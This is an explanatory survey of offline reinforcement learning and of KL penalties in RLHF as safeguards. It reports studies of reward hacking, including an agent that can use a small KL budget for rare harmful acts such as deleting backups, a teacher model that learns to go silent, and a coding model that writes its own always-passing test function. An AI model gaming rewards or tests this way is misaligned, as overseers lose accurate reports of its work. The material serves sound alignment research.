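Across 12 datasets, HiP3 averaged 88.6 on the same tasks and 77.3 on changed ones. MBPO, which learned from scratch in the same number of online steps, averaged 71.9 and 59.4, the best of the other methods in the paper's main table. However, HiP3 also ran 100 policies for up to 500 steps each, which can take 50,000 steps that the budget of 100,000 doesn't include. When the designers ranked the policies by fitted Q evaluation, which needs no trial runs, the average on four changed tasks fell only from 82.1 to 78.4. That is encouraging for estimates made from recorded data, though the agent still had 100,000 steps in which to recover from a poor choice.

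HiP3's performance also drops before it improves. The typical run took about 12,000 steps to return to its starting level, and the slowest took 38,000. On the changed task with random Hopper data, the score fell to 11.2 on average at its lowest point, close to that of a random policy. The designers suggest keeping the original offline policy as a fallback during this period.

### Robots, factories and hospitals

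All the HiP3 results come from simulated robots. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* also tests the four-legged ANYmal-D in simulation. A larger lambda lowered the reward in the learned model and brought it closer to the reward in a physics simulator. The gap narrowed in the same way whether the world model had been trained with fixed or adaptive rollout lengths. The dataset contained about 6 million steps recorded in a simulator while a policy was learning to walk, so it ranged from random movements to competent ones.

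The lambda with the smallest gap isn't always the best one. Suppose a policy trained with a lambda of 0 earns 100 in the model and 40 in reality, one trained with a lambda of 1 earns 70 and 65, and one trained with a lambda of 5 earns 30 in both. The gap is smallest with a lambda of 5, but the robot does best with a lambda of 1. The designer also has to run the policy outside the model to measure the gap, which the ANYmal-D researchers could do only because they had a simulator.

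The evidence from hardware is thinner, because the later ANYmal-D study couldn't repeat Li, Krause and Hutter's 2025 experiment on real robots.

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov tested behaviour cloning and two cautious methods, CQL and TD3+BC, on the Industrial Benchmark, a simulated control problem, and on benchmarks for energy management and finance. They tried the same number of settings for each method and averaged each policy's return over 100 test episodes and three training runs. When only a few policies could be tested, cloning was competitive with both cautious methods. None of these tests involved a working plant, so they don't measure how much a factory would gain.

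In medicine, the designer may have only patient records. HiP3's procedure would mean trying up to 100 candidate policies on patients, and the hospital's estimates would fail for treatments with many decisions. The designers of the ventilation and sepsis methods described earlier would face this problem before a hospital could use them. A cautious designer could limit the new policy to a few decisions per patient, or to small departures from what doctors already do, so that enough records match the policy to check it.

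## Does staying close to a base model keep a language model's behaviour safe?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is the policy, the text so far is the state, and the next token is the action. Developers first train the model to predict large amounts of existing text. The resulting base model imitates the people who wrote that text, much as behaviour cloning imitates recorded actions.

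Many developers then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

1. They fine-tune the base model on examples of good answers.
2. They show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then fit a reward model, a network that scores answers, to these choices. If one answer scores a point more than another, the reward model predicts that people will prefer it 73% of the time.
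3. They train the language model to write answers that score highly, minus a price for departing from a reference model π₀, usually the one from step 1:

reward(answer) − beta × log(π(answer) / π₀(answer))

The average of log(π/π₀) over the answers that the trained model π writes is the KL divergence KL(π‖π₀). The penalty therefore works like the KL constraints used in offline learning, with the reference model π₀ in place of the behaviour policy.

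The problem is also the same. The developer doesn't need a dynamics model, because the next state is just the old text plus one token, but the reward is a learned estimate that is reliable only for answers like those that people compared. Optimization leads the language model towards answers whose reward is overestimated. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes the penalty's main purpose as keeping the policy where the reward model's errors are small. It cites a 2023 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in which true quality began to fall once the KL divergence grew too large, while the learned reward kept rising.

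### The price of a rare act

Suppose the base model behaves in a certain way in one episode in a million, and a new policy does so every time but is otherwise unchanged. The new policy's KL divergence from the base model is log(1,000,000), or about 13.8 nats. Over an episode of 1,000 tokens, that averages about 0.014 nats per token, which is easy to overlook if the developer monitors only the average.

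| Chance under the base model | Chance under the new policy | Total KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1% | 0.08 |
| 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 |
| 1 in a million | 50% | 6.2 |
| 1 in a million | 100% | 13.8 |
| 1 in a billion | 100% | 20.7 |

Making the behaviour a thousand times rarer under the base model adds only 6.9 nats to the penalty. The penalty also doesn't grow with episode length if the unlikely part comes at the start. After that, the base model may predict that the text will continue the same way, so the remaining tokens add almost nothing.

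With a penalty, the policy gains from always behaving this way if the extra reward exceeds 13.8 × beta, which is 1.38 points when beta is 0.1. At that beta, the best policy takes the rare act 2.2% of the time if the act earns 1 extra point, and 99.8% of the time if it earns 2.

The penalty is much larger for complicated behaviour. A plan that needs 100 tokens, each with a 10% chance under the base model, incurs a penalty of 230 nats. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the behaviour is good, so a brilliant answer that the base model gives once in a million attempts is penalised as much as an equally rare harmful one.

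### Imitating someone trustworthy

Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that staying close to a base model is a weaker safeguard when the model is a careful predictor of people the developer trusts. The penalty keeps the agent close to a prediction of those people, and the prediction may allow things they would never do, so the penalty may not achieve the goal in the paper's title.

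Suppose a trusted administrator would never delete the company's backups, but a base model trained on her behaviour gives deletion a probability of one in 1,000. The model imitates her very well, since the KL divergence from her behaviour to its prediction is only 0.001 nats. For an agent that always deletes the backups, the KL divergence from its behaviour to the model's prediction is 6.9 nats, but the divergence to the administrator's behaviour is infinite.

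More data might be expected to solve this. Cohen and colleagues prove that it helps very little for an idealized predictor called Solomonoff induction, which considers every hypothesis that a computer program can express and gives each one a weight that halves with every extra bit in the program. Their proof works as follows:

1. Take any hypothesis about how the trusted people behave, and choose an event that has never happened, such as a new kind of message arriving.
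2. Build a twin of the hypothesis that makes the same predictions until the event happens, then predicts that the people will pursue maximal reward.
3. The twin's program is longer only by the description of the event, the reward and a few other items. If these take 20 bits, the twin has 1/2²⁰, or about a millionth, of the original's weight.
4. Before the event, both hypotheses predict the same things, so no amount of data can lower the twin's weight relative to the original's.
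5. When the event happens, the agent can follow the twins' policy at a cost of about 20 × log 2, or 13.9 nats.

With more data, fewer simple events remain that have never happened, so the simplest one takes more bits to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that this number of bits grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting road conditions missing from enormous datasets.

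The theorem shows that a high-reward policy close to the base model exists, but not that training will find it. Its idealized predictor is Solomonoff induction, which is impossible to compute, and a neural network may assign probabilities differently. The danger also depends on near-maximal reward being harmful, which is plausible for an agent that could seize control of its own reward but not for every task. Cohen and colleagues reply that the idealized predictor represents very careful, open-minded reasoning, so its failure is a reason for concern as predictors improve.

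They also tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, then a strong open model. One copy played a student, and a second copy, trained with reinforcement learning, played a teacher. The teacher earned a reward between 0 and 1 according to how positive each of the student's replies sounded. It had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation instead of a fixed penalty. With a fixed penalty, the teacher had either ignored the penalty after finding a high-reward strategy or never learned anything.

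The teacher allowed 20 nats of divergence from the base model learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, and short turns left room for more rewards. The teacher used most of this allowance in its first few replies, after which the base model expected silence to continue. With 10 nats, the teacher managed this only some of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts and judged the untrained teacher better in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat teacher and 89% with the 20-nat one.

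When conversations were longer but the divergence budget was the same, empty replies were about as frequent as in shorter conversations at 10 nats and more frequent at 20, so the total divergence matters more than the average per token. A policy that is always silent can stay within 10 nats only if the base model gives silence a probability of at least one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers repeatedly ignore students in that many real conversations, which suggests that the agent is further from real teachers than from the base model, though they did not measure this.

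The experiment covered only six trained agents, after the researchers discarded a seventh that had learned poorly, and the failure was unhelpful rather than dangerous. The experiment also didn't test whether reward-maximizing policies tend to be simple, because silence is simple for other reasons. But it does show that an agent can use a small budget to make one permanent change in its behaviour.

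### What "mightn't" requires

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the principle to "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis about the trusted person assigns to it.

| | Reply | Wait | Delete the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Hypothesis 3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
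| Average | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Lowest | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 |

An agent can always delete the file while diverging from the average by 3.4 nats. Its divergence from the lowest probabilities would be infinite, because the lowest probability of deletion is zero. The lowest probabilities add up to 0.8, and the imitator asks a person for help in the remaining 20% of cases.

If the plausible hypotheses include the true description of the trusted person, the lowest probability that any of them gives an action is never above the person's true probability of taking it. The agent's KL divergence from the cautious imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the person, so limiting the first also limits the second. The designer can make the true description as likely as they choose, short of certainty, to be among the plausible hypotheses by keeping enough of them, but only if the original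 list includes it.

The method also needs people to be available to help. An earlier proof by Cohen and others shows that if the probability of asking for help at each step is cubed, the sum of these cubes over unlimited time is finite. The probability could therefore fall as slowly as one over the square root of the number of steps, which would mean about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

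Nobody has a practical way to compute such an imitator for a language model, so Cohen and colleagues have no experiments on it. A small ensemble might approximate it, but they are reluctant to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant hypotheses. The models in an ensemble can make the same error, as with the dynamics models discussed earlier. The method may also limit what a very capable agent can achieve, since it rules out useful actions that the trusted people might not take.

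### When a few rewards are wildly wrong

Unlike Cohen and colleagues, who question the base model, Kwa and colleagues question the reward, and their argument applies even if the base model is perfectly trustworthy. They write the learned reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the reward model's error. In their analysis, whether staying close to the base model keeps behaviour safe depends on how common extreme errors are.

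A distribution is heavy-tailed if very large values become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose the chance that the base model's answer gets a reward above t is 1/t³, which is heavy-tailed. A policy can then raise the chance of such answers to 10/t and leave everything else almost the same. Its average reward rises by roughly 10 or more, whatever t is, but the KL divergence shrinks as t grows:

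| Reward exceeded, t | Chance under the base model | Chance under the policy | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 0.02 |

If the extreme rewards are all errors, the answers are no better on average than the base model's, although the reward is much higher and the KL divergence is close to zero. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They use "catastrophic" to mean that optimization brings no gain in true value, even if no disaster follows.

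When rewards are light-tailed, the policy can't do this. If rewards follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 10 requires a KL divergence of at least 50 nats from the base model. Kwa and colleagues prove that when X and V are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, lowering beta can raise the true value without limit.

Independence between the reward model's error and an answer's true value V is a strong assumption. In one counterexample, V follows a normal distribution, and the reward model makes errors only on ordinary answers (V between −1 and 1). The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of V. Yet the average V of answers goes to zero as their reward rises, because the highest rewards all go to overrated ordinary answers.

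To find out which case applies in practice, the researchers examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked light-tailed, except that Starling's results on random tokens were ambiguous.

They also searched for token sequences that Starling overrated. The highest-scoring ones got only about 2 points, and Llama was extremely unlikely to generate them. Using the top one 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence from Llama and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

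These tests measured the reward rather than its error, on models that are now several years old. A light-tailed reward makes heavy-tailed errors unlikely but doesn't exclude them, and the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. The result also doesn't explain Gao, Schulman and Hilton's finding, since independent light-tailed errors shouldn't make true quality fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and true quality are related. They conclude that the KL penalty can't be the whole reason RLHF has worked.

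A developer can rule out catastrophic Goodhart by keeping the reward within a fixed range, but this can be harmful. Real financial returns are heavy-tailed, so a trading agent with a capped reward would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. A cap also doesn't prevent acts that are rare under the base model but add little to the penalty for departing from it, as the silent-teacher experiment shows with its bounded reward.

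### Ensembles of reward models

Between 2023 and 2024, several groups applied an uncertainty penalty like MOPO's to RLHF. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes combining the scores of several reward models by taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average.

Suppose three reward models score an honest answer 2, 2 and 2, and a misleading answer 1, 1 and 7. The misleading answer has the higher average, 3 to 2, because one model badly overrates it. The honest answer has the higher minimum, 2 to 1. The third rule subtracts lambda times the variance from the average. The misleading answer's scores have a variance of 8, so this rule ranks the honest answer higher only if the designer sets lambda above 0.125.

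Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* that the KL penalty can become a bonus for a single answer. This happens when the policy gives the answer a lower probability than the starting model did, which makes the log ratio of the two probabilities negative. They therefore keep the KL penalty and also subtract from the reward a multiple of the standard deviation of five reward models' scores. To save computation, the five models share one large network, and each has a small set of extra weights. A training term encourages those weights to differ.

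The tests used a 1.3-billion-parameter policy for summarization and a 7-billion-parameter policy for question answering. Without the uncertainty penalty, the policy exploited even the average of the five reward models. With the penalty, its learned reward was lower, but its score from a separate "gold" reward model was higher. The summarization results come from four random seeds.

The gold model was a substitute for human judgement. Encouraging variety helped little with the smaller reward model, which predicted the gold model's preferences between summaries 69.7% of the time with or without it. Zhai and colleagues also acknowledge that the penalty can discourage good but slightly unusual answers. They cite Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), who write in their title that reward-model ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a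 way the designer didn't intend.

Later work refines the rules. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) combines the lowest reward implied by an ensemble with a KL penalty. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) argues that a reward model should predict a distribution of possible rewards, and that existing ways of combining scores are approximations or limiting cases of a single formula for using that distribution.

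### Cautious training followed by more training

Developers often train a model on fixed preference data, then continue with reinforcement learning on its own answers. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that the model exploits the reward model more in the second stage if the first stage kept it close to familiar behaviour, though the reverse might be expected.

The researchers trained Qwen3-14B with direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model, at three strengths of the pull towards the starting model (beta of 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38). They then trained each version on school mathematics problems with rewards from three small reward models. To measure reward hacking, they rescaled the learned reward and the share of correct answers by their starting values, then added up the amounts by which the reward exceeded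 the share of correct answers over training. The totals were 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8 in order of increasing beta, so the model with the strongest pull seemed to do the most reward hacking.

The evidence is weak for several reasons:

- There are only three results, one for each beta. Three results in a random order would rise steadily one time in six, so the perfect correlation can't be statistically significant at the 5% level that the paper claims.
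- The gap was negative for most of the training. By the paper's own definition, this means that correct answers improved more than the learned reward did, but the paper interprets it as the reverse. For the least cautious model the gap fell to −3 million, probably because the calculation divided by a starting score of zero plus a tiny constant.
- The penalty in the second stage also grew with beta, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two stages.
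- The proposed explanation is that cautious training makes the answers less varied. But a measure of their variety was nearly the same in all three models, and the proof in the appendix shows that caution should increase it.

The hypothesis could still be right. In the HiP3 experiments on simulated robots, the pessimistic policies did worse than the optimistic ones when learning continued on a changed task. Testing it on language models would require repeated runs at more values of beta, with the second-stage penalty held fixed.

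### Long training runs

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, provide stronger evidence that a KL penalty can fail, though in a different way. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with checkable answers, so there was no learned reward to exploit. The model's reward kept rising in training, but after a while its accuracy on new competition problems fell. They then resumed training from the best version, using KL penalties of several strengths to keep the model close to it.

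KL penalties with a coefficient of 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 only delayed the fall. A coefficient of 1 prevented it but also stopped the model from improving. Huang and colleagues describe 0.001, the coefficient used for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, as typical. The comparison covers one model and one benchmark, but two ways of estimating the KL divergence gave the same result.

Their explanation concerns the direction of the KL divergence. Suppose the reference model solves half of its problems by algebra and half by geometry, and the policy uses algebra 99.9% of the time. KL(π‖π₀), the quantity in the penalty, is only 0.69 nats, because the policy does nothing that the reference wouldn't do. The reverse, KL(π₀‖π), is 2.76 nats and would grow without limit as the policy's use of geometry approached zero. A policy can stay close to its base model by the usual measure while losing most of the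 variety in its methods.

Huang and colleagues instead include one correct answer from the reference model in every group of answers that the policy learns from, and optimize a mixture of the two models. This raised average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks from 40.6% to 45.8% for one model and from 45.6% to 54.3% for a second, Qwen3-8B-Base.

The problem may come from the training process rather than from the penalty's ideal solution. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, note that the best policy under a KL penalty keeps the base model's relative probabilities for answers with equal reward. If algebraic and geometric solutions to a problem were equally successful, the policy would keep using both. In a small test with 100 actions and two equally rewarded regions, reinforcement learning with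 any KL penalty above zero found both regions. They also point out that developers sometimes omit the penalty and instead rely on the policy staying fairly close to the base model because training starts there and rarely continues until the policy stops changing.

The clearest recent evidence for the penalty comes from *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), which studies a model learning to write programs. The model could cheat by defining its own test function that always reports success. The untrained model never did this, but after reinforcement learning without a penalty, the model cheated in 49.8% of its answers under one type of prompt. Raising the weight of a KL penalty suppressed the cheating, but the model's accuracy then stayed within 3 percentage points of the untrained model's, so it gained little from training.

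Some developers try to avoid this trade-off by periodically replacing the reference with the current policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that such resets led to policies on which the reward model was more accurate. A different method, which favours solutions where small changes to the weights have little effect, beat a KL penalty across the paper's experiments. Huang and colleagues also got higher accuracy with resets than with a fixed reference.

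But with resets, as with a trust region, nothing limits how far the policy can move from the base model in total. Suppose a cheat has a one-in-a-million chance under the base model and earns an extra reward of 5 × beta. With a fixed reference, the best policy cheats 0.015% of the time, however long training lasts. If training reaches the best policy before each reset, the best policy cheats 2.2% of the time after one reset and 77% after two.
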